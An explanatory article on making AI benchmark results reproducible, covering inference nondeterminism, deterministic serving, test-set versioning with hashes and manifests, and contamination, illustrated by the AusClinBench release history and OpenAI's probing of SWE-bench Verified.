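# Reproducible evaluation of AI systems that do not repeat themselves: versioned test sets, deterministic checks and score distributions

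## What can be held fixed when an AI system varies

An AI evaluation, or benchmark, is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use the scores to compare models, and governments have begun to use them to judge how dangerous a model might be. Both uses assume that repeating the measurement would give about the same score. That assumption is less safe for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because a model can answer the same question differently a minute later, and the company that runs it can change or withdraw it. Reproducible evaluation is the set of methods for getting a dependable measurement despite these problems. Evaluators hold constant what they can, record what they can't, and repeat the measurement often enough to see how much the score varies.

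The system under test is what is being evaluated, either a model alone or a model with its prompts, tools and surrounding program. The instrument is everything that turns the system's outputs into a reported result. An item is one question or task, and a run is one complete pass of the system over all the items.

### Why the same request gives different outputs

The most familiar cause of variation is sampling, which is deliberate. An LLM writes in tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software samples one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the less probable tokens are to be picked. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

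A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should in theory make its output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives the clearest explanation. The lab prompted one open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

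Computers store floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up after each shuffle, and got 102 different totals.

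Running an LLM consists largely of computing long sums. A server groups requests into batches because graphics processors (GPUs) work most efficiently that way. The kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, split the work differently depending on the batch size. When the batch is small, a kernel may cut one long sum into pieces so that no processor core sits idle, but it leaves the sum whole when the batch is large. The two methods round differently, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

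A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same outputs, but each user controls only one of those requests. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel cores finish, a common explanation for varying outputs, is mostly not the cause. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives the same bits every time, and generating text from an LLM normally involves no operation in which the finishing order matters.

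Differences this small change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran ten exam questions through four models in batches of 2 to 16 and tracked the token probabilities instead of the text. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. Longer answers are more likely to change because they contain more tokens that could flip. Rounding noise also affects systems that sample at higher temperatures, by shifting the probabilities they sample from. Once one token flips, the model generates everything after it from a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes this cascade in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and reports that changing the number or version of GPUs can also cause it.

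A system's outputs can also vary for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, point to chained model calls and to inconsistencies in the data and outside services that a system consults. An agent that searches the web, for example, may find different pages from one day to the next. The company that serves the model can be another source of variation. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the model's weights (its learned numbers) at lower precision or accepts shorter inputs. A provider can also change its configuration partway through an evaluation, and the change may be hard to spot in an average score.

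Providers also update the model itself. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, complained that nobody outside OpenAI could tell when or how it updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered dated snapshots of both, but kept each for only a few months, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that year in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology.

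### What determinism costs

Engineers can remove the batch effect by using batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical.

Deterministic serving slowed the job in the original test, on a smaller model and one GPU, from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some work on one kernel. Later measurements looked worse. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case in which only one of eleven requests in progress needed a deterministic answer, but the whole batch had to go through the slow kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. In January 2026, deterministic serving was still largely a tool for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) put the loss of throughput at up to 74% and proposed a way to reduce it. Most ordinary kernels give a token the same result at any position in a batch, provided the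 batch keeps the same shape, so the server can pad its batches to a fixed shape and keep most of the fast kernels.

The slowdown from deterministic serving has since shrunk considerably. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant individually, but the serving software picks a different kernel, or different settings for it, as the batch changes. Their program finds the few values through which the batch influences that choice and fixes them in advance. On two open models spread over four GPUs, the time per output token was 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal figure, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two widely used serving programs. This depends on tuning the settings to the expected traffic, and one test took more than four times as long with settings tuned for the wrong kind. An evaluator who runs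 a test overnight can probably tolerate such a delay, but a company with paying customers may not, which may be why hosted models rarely offer determinism.

Xin and colleagues also write down what an output depends on, and their formula shows how far determinism can take an evaluator:

*y* = *F*(*x*, *s*; *M*, *D*, *T*; *B*)

Here *y* is the output, and the table defines the other symbols. Batch invariance means that *F* returns the same bits for every *B* when nothing else changes.

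| What the output depends on | If the evaluator runs the model | If a provider hosts it |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, the prompt | Evaluator fixes it | Evaluator fixes it, apart from anything the provider adds |
| *s*, the random seed for sampling | Evaluator fixes it | Fixed only if the provider accepts a seed |
| *M*, the model's weights and code | Fixed for as long as the evaluator keeps the files | Fixed until the provider updates or retires the model |
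| *D*, the deployment: GPUs, serving software and its version | Fixed while the set-up lasts | The provider's choice, often undisclosed |
| *T*, the kernel settings | Evaluator fixes them | The provider's choice |
| *B*, the state of the batch | Batch-invariant serving removes its effect | Fixed only if the provider serves that way |

Determinism removes *B* from the formula but not *M*. Once a provider withdraws a hosted model, nobody can compute *F*, and an evaluator can no longer regenerate the outputs even with exact instructions for doing so. People can still study and grade any outputs that were saved.

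### Three aims that the word "reproducible" covers

People who ask for reproducible results may want the same output again, the same measurement again, or agreement with someone else's independent measurement. An evaluation can achieve one of these without the others.

Xin and colleagues gave a model the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test at three levels of server load, with ordinary serving software and no sampling. Load alone changed the text of 790 answers and the final answer to 33 problems. Accuracy still varied little (93.71%, 93.93% and 94.01%), because the changed answers went in both directions and nearly cancelled. The same experiment included two deterministic set-ups, each of which reproduced its own text exactly at the higher loads. One scored 93.63% and the other 94.16%. That gap is within what chance would produce, but repeating either set-up could not have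 shown this, because a deterministic set-up resolves near-ties the same way on every run.

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for the other two aims: repeatability and reproducibility. JCGM's *measurement repeatability*, from the international vocabulary that a joint committee of standards organisations maintains, defines repeatability as "measurement precision under a set of repeatability conditions of measurement". Precision is how closely repeated readings agree, whether or not they are right. According to JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, those conditions include the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with repeated measurements on the same or similar objects over a short period. JCGM's *measurement reproducibility* defines reproducibility as "measurement precision under reproducibility conditions of measurement",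 where the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. The measuring systems may also follow different procedures. In a note, JCGM asks for a statement of which conditions changed and which did not, as far as is practical.

Both definitions apply to AI with little change. Both are matters of degree, so it is more useful to report how much results disagree under stated conditions than to call a benchmark reproducible or not. The "short period" matters more for a hosted model than for a steel bar, since the model may be different next month. The note about changed conditions matters because AI evaluators often change one thing and assume it makes no difference.

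Changing the hardware sometimes changes a model's score substantially. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs and memory. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one small model's accuracy differed by up to 8 percentage points between clusters, and another's by 6. Eight points is only two to three problems, because on a test this short each answer has a large effect on the score. Even so, a five-point gain over a rival's published score on such a test would be very weak evidence of improvement if the two scores came from different hardware.

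### The parts of the instrument, and where the system under test begins

The measuring instrument in an AI evaluation has five parts: the test items, with whatever a grader needs to mark them; the environment, meaning the files, tools and network that the system can reach while it works; the harness, the program that presents items, collects outputs, calls the graders and stores the results; the graders, which may be code, people or another language model; and the analysis that turns marks into the published number. A change in any of these parts can change the score even when the system under test stays the same.

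The harness is the part people most easily forget to hold fixed. This is the evaluation program, and harnesses differ in how they word the prompt, run the model and extract the final answer from its text. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models through two popular harnesses with the same hardware, settings and seeds. On AIME'24, one model scored 26.6% in both harnesses, while the other model scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the second. With three passes over 30 problems, that gap is four answers in ninety, so chance may account for some of it, but it is large enough to reorder a crowded ranking.

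The scaffold, the program that turns a model into an agent by managing its tools, context and repeated calls, is harder to classify. If a buyer wants to know how well a company's coding agent fixes bugs, the scaffold is part of the system under test, and the evaluator should run it as shipped. If a researcher compares five models by placing each in the same plain scaffold, the scaffold is a condition of the measurement. The researcher holds it fixed along with the instrument, and the result is about each model *in that scaffold*, which may suit one model better than another. The scaffold is part of the system if the subject named in the report's headline would get the credit when a better scaffold raised the score.

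Evaluation software can contain parts of both the system being tested and the instrument that measures it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts agent scaffolding among the functions of evaluation packages such as Inspect, along with error handling and logging. Upgrading one package may therefore change both the system and the instrument.

The Network's guidance is the nearest thing to an agreed international position on what to hold fixed. The Network, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. Its guidance is for outside evaluators who run automated tests of what models can do. Under the guidance, evaluators should always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders, but how they obtain the outputs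 may vary with the purpose of the test. They should hold the prompt and settings constant when testing whether a given prompt works better on one model than another. When testing what each model is capable of, they should adapt the prompt to the model, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what it could do with a suitable one.

Tuning settings separately for each model seems right, but it is easy to abuse. An evaluator who tries forty prompts on a favoured model and two on its rival gives the favourite an unfair advantage. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, and to tune on different items from those used for the published score. As a starting point it suggests two to five items for exploration, then 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. These rules stop evaluators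 from fitting prompts to the test, but they don't ensure equal tuning effort across models, which a comparison of best performances also needs.

The same document also lets evaluators refine a rubric after they have seen some early outputs. This is consistent with the rule on grading if every output in the comparison is graded with the final rubric.

### The prime-number dispute of 2023

A test that stays the same can still mislead, as one did in the summer of 2023. Chen and colleagues compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One of their tests had 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 prime?", with an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took GPT-4's drop as proof that it had got worse.

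Narayanan and Kapoor found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They added 500 composite numbers in the same range, each the product of two primes above 30, so that the last digit would not give the answer away. On the full set, the collapse in accuracy disappeared. The March GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June GPT-4 called almost every number composite, while GPT-3.5 had moved the opposite way. AI as Normal Technology judged all four versions "equally awful". Even when a model listed the possible divisors, as the March GPT-4 often did, it usually gave a verdict without doing the divisions.

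The original test contained only primes, so its scores could not separate the ability to recognize primes from a habit of answering "prime". Let *a* be the share of primes that a model calls prime, and *b* the share of composites that it calls prime. Accuracy is *a* on a primes-only test and (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2, or ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2, on a balanced test. A model that ignores the number has *a* = *b*, so it scores 50% on the balanced test whatever its habit, but it can score anything from 0 to 100% on the primes-only test. When its habit changes from "prime" to "composite", *a* and *b* fall together, so its primes-only score drops by 95 points while its balanced score stays at 50%.

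A system that has lost the ability to answer yes-or-no questions should move towards a score of 50%, so the figure of 2.4% was itself a warning. A score near zero means the system gave the same wrong answer nearly every time, which suggests a fixed habit or an unbalanced test, and here there were both.

The snapshots did behave differently, as originally reported, and Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced one of the changes: the June GPT-4 answered only yes or no, without any reasoning. They distinguish capability, which a model acquires in its long and expensive initial training, from behaviour, which developers adjust cheaply and often afterwards. A business whose software relied on the old behaviour would have suffered whichever of the two had changed. But the numbers could not support the popular reading that GPT-4 had lost an ability it had in March.

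The paper's programming test involved the same confusion. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the judging site could not run. In both months, the grader checked whether the raw text would run. That check is useful if a program will use the text unchanged, but it doesn't show whether the code inside the marks was correct.

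## How test sets are fixed and versioned

Narayanan and Kapoor made a different test when they added composite numbers to the prime-number test, so scores on the two versions cannot be compared. A score means little unless the reader knows exactly which questions produced it. The benchmark's name is often not enough, because maintainers correct, extend and reword tests without renaming them.

Test set maintainers usually follow a practice from software engineering. They publish a release, which is a fixed copy of the test with its own version label, and never edit it. If they find a mistake, they publish a new release and leave the old one in place.

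### Choosing and freezing the items

A release starts with a written rule for which items to include, because without one, whoever adds items later will probably add a different kind. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that try to detect malicious Skills, which are installable packages of instructions and scripts that extend an AI agent. The researchers collected 182,699 records from 13 public sources. They included a record as malicious only if they could recover the Skill itself, trace it to a fixed revision of its source and keep the evidence for calling it malicious. A warning from an automatic scanner was not enough. After they removed duplicates and conflicts, 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign Skills remained.

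The maintainers then freeze the text and answers, along with anything else that decides how an item counts. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) tests machine-learning methods for protecting electricity grids on simulated recordings cut into 50-millisecond windows. Some windows make no sense for some tasks. For example, a fault on a busbar (a junction in a substation) has no position along a power line, so the task of locating faults on lines leaves it out. Two teams that left out different windows would get different scores from the same recordings, so the benchmark fixes the list of valid windows. It also fixes which recordings are for training and which are for testing.

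A test set for software tasks has to specify more than the text of each task. SWE-bench asks models to fix real bugs in open-source projects and grades each fix by running the project's code. Its *Versioning System* assigns each item a version of its project, because the version determines which installation instructions the code needs.

An answer can also go out of date, so it helps to store the evidence for it. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) has 142 questions about the rules Australian doctors work under, such as which medicines the government subsidises and which vaccines it funds. Each question is stored with the address of its source, the date Epstein read it, the exact sentence that supports the answer and the date the rule took effect. A program fetches the sources again and checks that the sentences are still there.

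### What a content hash proves

A content hash is a short string computed from the bytes of a file. SHA-256, the method Wang and colleagues use, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the maintainers publish the hash of a test file, users can compare it with the hash of their own copy, and a match means the copies are identical.

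That guarantee holds only if nobody has changed the published hash. Anyone who can replace a file on a website can probably replace the hash beside it, so it is safer to publish the hash somewhere else as well, such as in the paper.

Hashes are also useful for questions that maintainers keep secret. Epstein published 30 of his questions and held back the other 112 to keep them out of training data. He recommends publishing a hash of the held-out set but has not done so. If he did, he could show the questions to an auditor years later and prove that they had not changed.

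A record can match its hash and still have the wrong label. Wang and colleagues found four records with identical text for the same spreadsheet Skill, and their source had labelled two benign and two malicious. These labels are not necessarily mistakes, because the source may have been labelling the scenario around the Skill, which the text leaves out. Across all their sources, 34 texts appeared with both labels, and the team excluded them all.

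Two items with different hashes can still be nearly identical. Removing exact copies cut the 8,414 malicious records to 7,562, and ignoring formatting differences cut them to 7,539. Many near-copies remained. For example, two Skills for summarising YouTube videos have the same workflow and section order, but one has an extra block of prerequisites. When the team grouped the texts by similarity, they got only 4,588 families. A test set with no duplicate hashes may therefore contain much less independent evidence than its item count suggests.

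A hash also doesn't prove that the evaluator ran the published file. Five of the malicious Skills contained sensitive credentials, so Wang and colleagues tested detectors on the originals and published cleaned versions. They disclose this, and five texts in 9,740 will hardly change a score, but someone who downloads the set can't repeat the experiment on exactly the same inputs.

### When the name is the only reference

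A benchmark that evaluators fetch by name can change without their noticing. XLANG Lab, a group at the University of Hong Kong, makes OSWorld, a test of whether AI agents can operate a desktop computer. The lab checked the tasks in four rounds before the first release in April 2024, but still received about 300 reports of problems. In July 2025 it published a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, and kept the data and code at the same addresses. A script written in 2024 would therefore have downloaded a different test in August 2025, with no error message. On its *OSWorld* page, XLANG Lab tells users of the latest version to compare their results with the new results, but only people who read the page will see this notice.

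A test set run by a harness can change while the version number in its configuration file stays the same. lm-evaluation-harness is a widely used open-source program that runs many benchmarks, each described by a small configuration file. The examples in its *Your First Task* identify a data set by its name on Hugging Face, a site that hosts data sets and models, but give no revision, so the harness downloads whatever the owner has most recently put there. Each example also has the line "version: 1.0", but that number belongs to the configuration file. If the owner of the data corrected ten answers, the scores would change but the file would still have version 1.0.

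An evaluator can easily fix this by using the configuration's field for extra download arguments to request one specific revision of the data.

### Tags and release manifests

A tag is a readable name, such as v1.2, for one saved state of a project. Most benchmark projects use the version-control program Git, which also gives every saved state a hash computed from its contents and history. An owner can move an ordinary Git tag to a different state, so an "immutable" tag stays fixed only if the owner leaves it in place or the hosting service prevents changes. Citing the hash next to the tag identifies the exact state even if the tag later moves.

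A single tag is not enough for a test with many moving parts. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld 2.0*, describe 108 long office and professional tasks, such as filing an expense claim from a pile of receipts. The agent works on a real desktop and uses 31 websites that the team built or hosts itself, among them imitations of a bank and an email service. A change to any of these could alter the scores, so each release has a manifest, a file that lists the exact version of every component:

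- the tag of the task data
- the tag of the website code
- the tag of the benchmark's own code
- the hashes of the tasks
- the definitions of the Ubuntu machine images, one for each cloud or local provider

Yuan and colleagues used release v2026.06.24 for the experiments in the paper. To make a correction, they create new tags and a new manifest and leave the old ones unchanged. They allow comparisons only between results from the same official release. For every run, they also record the release, tags, provider, machine image and whether it passed verification, so that nobody mistakes a developer's local experiment for an official result.

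No manifest can freeze the open web, which agents may browse during a task. Language models also grade work that accounts for 11.53% of the total score. The list above does not include these grading models, so they stay the same only if the benchmark's code specifies them.

Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page describes it as a separate and harder benchmark, so the "2.0" in the title does not mark a corrected edition of the old test. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified and completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Someone who took the two for editions of the same test would misread this gap as a sharp decline in the model's performance.

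### Which changes need a new version

A new version is necessary when a change could alter the score of an unchanged system. Benchmarks mostly agree on how to apply this rule. Wang and colleagues record a clearer explanation or a corrected citation in the changelog without changing the version. They do the same for a new detector's result, which only adds a row to the table. If they correct a label or an item's text, they must issue a new release and recompute whatever depends on it. Oelhaf and colleagues require a new version for changes to labels, metrics, data splits, the list of valid windows or the measurements allowed as model input.

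Adding a new source of Skills to MaliciousSkillBench requires a new release, while EvEMTBench can add a whole electricity grid and leave existing results under their old version number. I think each rule suits its benchmark's data because of how the items interact.

A new source of Skills may contain texts that are already in the set, sometimes with the opposite label, and the conflict rule would then remove old items. Adding a grid to EvEMTBench, by contrast, leaves the old grids unchanged, and there is no overall score for it to shift. The current release, v1.1.0, has new data splits for pre-training, and results that depend on them carry that version number. Results from training and testing on a single grid keep the label v1.0.0.

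Identifying a result takes more than a version number. Wang and colleagues ask that each result be reported with the release, the evaluation protocol, the form of the input, the model and its configuration, and the metrics. In their own tests, changing the protocol changed the score on the same release. The same type of detector scored 0.932 out of 1 when they split the Skills into training and test data at random, and 0.665 when the test Skills came from sources absent from training.

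Harnesses give tasks version numbers that are separate from the data's. lm-evaluation-harness uses a single number for each task. Under its guide, task authors should raise this number after any "breaking change" and explain the change in a changelog. They decide what counts as breaking, so a reader who sees 1.0 become 2.0 has to open the changelog to learn whether the scores are affected.

Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tasks for the Inspect package, gives every task a version such as 3-A under its *Task Versioning* policy. The number rises when a change could make results non-comparable, for example a new prompt, different data or a repaired scoring rule. The letter advances when a change could break someone's commands, such as renaming the setting "max_toks" to "max_tokens". Scores from 3-B can be compared with those from 3-A but perhaps not with those from 4-B.

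The collection adopted this scheme on 18 February 2026, according to Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*. On 26 February, MLE-bench, which enters agents in machine-learning competitions, went from version 3-A to 4-B, partly because the maintainers raised the time limit per item to six minutes. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives the example of an evaluator who tests GPT-4o, upgrades the software and then tests GPT-5. If GPT-5 scores higher, some or all of the improvement could come from the extra time. To make the scores comparable, the evaluator can run GPT-4o on the new version or GPT-5 on the old one, provided that both the model and the version still work.

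Old versions of a test set do not always work. MLE-bench had moved to version 3-A a week earlier because one of its competitions, about recognising right whales, was no longer available. An evaluator can still install the earlier code, but doing so does not restore the missing data.

The software package has its own version number, which is easy to confuse with the task version, but the task version is the one to cite. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classifies fixes to scorers and data loading as patches, the smallest kind of package update. Such a fix can easily change scores, so after an upgrade that looks trivial, a task's new scores may not be comparable with its old ones.

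### AusClinBench from 1.0 to 1.4.1

AusClinBench went through six releases in about three months of 2026, and Epstein documents them unusually frankly.

| Release | What changed | Which scores remained comparable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 12–13 July | First run: 142 items, ten models | Scores within 1.0, apart from one item with inconsistent tags |
| 1.1, 6–7 September | Fifteen new models; repairs to two billing items, which became multiple choice | Scores within 1.1 only |
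| 1.2, 7 September | Nine more items became multiple choice; every model answered them again | Scores within 1.2, and with 1.3 and 1.4 |
| 1.3, 9 October | Two new models | All scores from 1.2 |
| 1.4, 13 October | One new model | All scores from 1.2 and 1.3 |
| 1.4.1, 23 October | One corrected answer key | Scores within 1.4.1, after re-grading of all 28 models |

The first release changed slightly between runs. Epstein scores questions on which the guideline gives no directive separately from the rest, and he moved one immunisation question out of that group. The records for nine of the ten July models still have the old tag, so the scoring program leaves that question out of their totals. The effect is at most 0.4 points. He could trace it because each run stored the tag it used.

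In release 1.1, adding models changed old scores. The benchmark excluded any item that no model had answered correctly, on the assumption that the question was probably unclear. Some of the September models answered a few of these items correctly, so the items returned to the test and counted against every July model. July scores moved by up to about 1.4 points. Repairs to the two billing items account for part of that change, but the two effects cannot be separated from the stored files, which is a good reason to make such changes in separate releases. Since 1.2, every item has had a correct answer from at least one model, so the rule has had no effect.

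The change to multiple choice fixed a grading fault. The grader accepted only exact matches, so it had marked "the entire limb" wrong when the key read "entire_limb". Adding the options changed the prompts, so all 25 models had to answer the converted items again. As a result, a July model's score in 1.2 combines July replies to 131 items with September replies to 11. If a provider had updated its model in between, the score would describe two different systems.

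The earlier rows did not change in releases 1.3 and 1.4, but not all rows with the same version number were produced under the same conditions. Epstein accessed the three new models through a different service, which did not let him set the temperature or enforce the answer format, so he lists them in a separate block.

The correction in 1.4.1 concerned how long a teenager should take preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. The answer key came from a 2017 review, which gave ten years or until age 21. The Australian guideline had changed the minimum in 2020 to five years or until age 21, whichever is longer. The program that rechecks sources missed the error, presumably because the 2017 article still contained the sentence with the old rule. The grader had marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current rule.

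Epstein could correct this without running any model again because the answer key plays no part in producing a reply. In the formula from the previous section, *y* = *F*(*x*, *s*; *M*, *D*, *T*; *B*), there is no term for the key. The key, *k*, enters only when the grader computes the score:

score = *G*(*y*, *k*)

Changing the key *k* leaves every stored reply *y* valid. Because grading is an exact comparison, applying the new key to the old replies gives the verdicts that a correct key would have given originally. Of the nineteen models that had given the right answer, eighteen gained a mark. The other had also declined to answer, which the rules do not count as correct. Eight models lost a mark, and each mark was worth 0.7 points.

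This worked for only half of the replies. Epstein had asked every question twice, once on its own and once with the relevant rule in the prompt. For the rheumatic fever question, that rule was the outdated text from 2017. Correcting it changes *x*, and nobody can tell from a stored reply what a model would have written given the corrected rule, so he marked the 28 results from prompts with the outdated rule as unmeasured.

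The release numbers are a poor guide to which releases changed existing scores. Releases 1.3 and 1.4 changed none, while 1.4.1, the smallest step in the series, changed almost all of them. Under the Inspect Evals scheme, the comparability number would have risen at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4.1 and stayed the same at 1.3 and 1.4. The AusClinBench website shows only the current release, which had reached 1.5.1 with the addition of Gemini 4 Argon, so a citation of the site without a release number already leads to a different table.

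## What a fixed test set loses with use

The main objection to freezing a test set is that a higher score on it may not mean a better model. Careful versioning shows that two systems answered the same questions, but not that the questions were new to both. Developers train new models on text from the internet, where popular test sets and their answers circulate, and they use the scores to guide changes to their models. A model that scores 80% in 2026 may therefore be no better at the underlying work than one that scored 70% on the same release of the test set in 2024.

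The objection depends on the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected performance on the specific items in the test set, while generalized accuracy is its expected performance on the wider population of similar items. Evaluators usually want to know generalized accuracy, but they measure benchmark accuracy.

### Contamination, selection, saturation and age

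Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. It can raise the model's accuracy on the benchmark while leaving its accuracy on new items roughly unchanged.

A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on its items. Suppose a company builds twenty equally good variants of a model and releases the one that scores highest on a 500-item test. If every variant has a true accuracy of 80%, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores will average about 3.3 points above 80%. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same items, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but it can build up when a whole field selects models on the same test for years. Keeping the items secret does not prevent this if developers can keep submitting models and seeing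 the scores.

Developers also train their models on the kind of task they expect in a test, such as answering multiple-choice exams. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from contamination and do not regard it as malpractice, but they argue that it still distorts comparisons. One model family may look better than another only because its developers trained it more on the test task. Fresh questions in the same format would probably not reveal this, because the training helps with those too.

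Saturation is a simpler problem. It occurs when scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates models. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was once a standard test for new methods. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), current methods reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in the 10,000 test images. A test with impossible items can saturate well below 100%.

Finally, a fixed answer key goes out of date as the world changes, as with the Australian rule on rheumatic fever. Pictures do too. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into classes, and models have to name the class. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that classes such as "car" and "cell phone" changed significantly in the decade after researchers assembled the collection. Accuracy on the old photographs may therefore be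 a poor guide to accuracy on new ones, even if no model has trained on the test.

### How OpenAI probed SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes its bugs from 12 public Python projects. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500, which it published as SWE-bench Verified. Model developers soon quoted the score with almost every major release. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that it would stop reporting the score. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had looked into the remaining failures and found that many came from faulty tests that reject correct fixes, and it had also found contamination.

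OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, which concerns Django, a program for building websites, the hidden tests require a new parameter called "edit_only" that the task description does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1, and it wrote matching code.

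OpenAI then automated the search for such memories. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, tests and original human-written fix, and had it question three other models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns to vary its prompts and could write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the other model had revealed, on a scale from "none" to "strong". Another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strong cases, and people reviewed the ones OpenAI published.

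All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2, given an ID and part of a one-line description, wrote out the exact fix, including its new condition.
- Claude Opus 4.5, given an ID and a summary of the change, named the right file and function and quoted the four lines of code that the fix had removed, along with the comment above them.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only an ID, produced details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers.

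The Gemini example is the most persuasive because the ID contains only the project's name and a number. The Claude example is weaker than it looks because the lines Claude quoted were in the project's public code before anyone fixed the bug. The prompt also said what the fix did, so Claude could have produced the lines from memory of the old code.

This evidence does not show how much contamination raised the scores. OpenAI found recall "for certain tasks" but did not say how many for each model. A model that can recall a fix may also be able to solve the task without recalling it. The fix that GPT-5.2 reproduced is two lines long, and the description nearly states it, so a good model would probably have solved that task anyway. Recall that takes 15 turns of prompting by a questioner who has the answer may also not affect an ordinary run. On the other hand, a model can benefit from exposure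 without being able to recite anything.

OpenAI reports evidence that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but gives no figure for the effect. The closest figure is the 31 nearly impossible tasks, which make up 6.2% of the test. The inflation could be smaller than that, since GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by good guessing, or larger, since memory may also have helped with easier tasks. A proper estimate would need the same model's results on comparable bugs that it cannot have seen, such as bugs fixed after its training ended. The three models also differ in ability, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the probing cannot show which company's scores gained most from contamination.

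I think OpenAI's decision was reasonable even without an estimate of the inflation. When six months of progress amounts to six points, an unknown few points of inflation makes that progress impossible to interpret. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same probing found contamination there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

### Remedies and what they cost

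The easiest remedy is a canary string, a unique run of characters that the maintainers put in every file of a test set. Developers can then remove any document containing the string from their training data. OpenAI recommends this, along with password-protecting the files. A canary works only if every developer filters for it, and only on copies that still contain it. It would have done little for the "edit_only" task, because Django's release notes are public documents that would not normally contain a benchmark's canary.

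Private items give stronger protection. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam both rely on unpublished questions written by experts. Such questions are expensive to write, and they don't stay completely secret, because testing a hosted model means sending them to its provider's servers. Many providers offer settings that stop them from storing prompts, but Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, note that evaluators must still trust the provider to keep its policy and every researcher who handles the questions to use the right settings. They propose treating a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over a network.

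Under that rule, a private test can be used on a hosted model only once, and few evaluators could afford to replace it each time. One compromise is to publish part of the test. The FACTS Grounding leaderboard publishes half of its items, so outsiders can see what the test is like, and the maintainers can compare each model's scores on the two halves. A model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it.

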